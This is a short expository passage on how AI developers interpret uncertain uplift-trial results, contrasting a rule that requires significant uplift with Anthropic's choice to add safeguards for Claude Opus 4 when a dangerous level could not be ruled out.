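How a developer responds to an uncertain result depends on its decision rule. Gupta and colleagues require a significant difference before they call uplift material. Under that rule, a small trial is likely to clear a model, because it can detect only very large effects. Anthropic used the opposite rule for Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released the model under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of uplift. Given the laboratory trial's result, a developer who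 waits for significant uplift would see no reason to act, while one who wants to rule out a doubling of success would add safeguards, because the confidence interval extends to 2.62.
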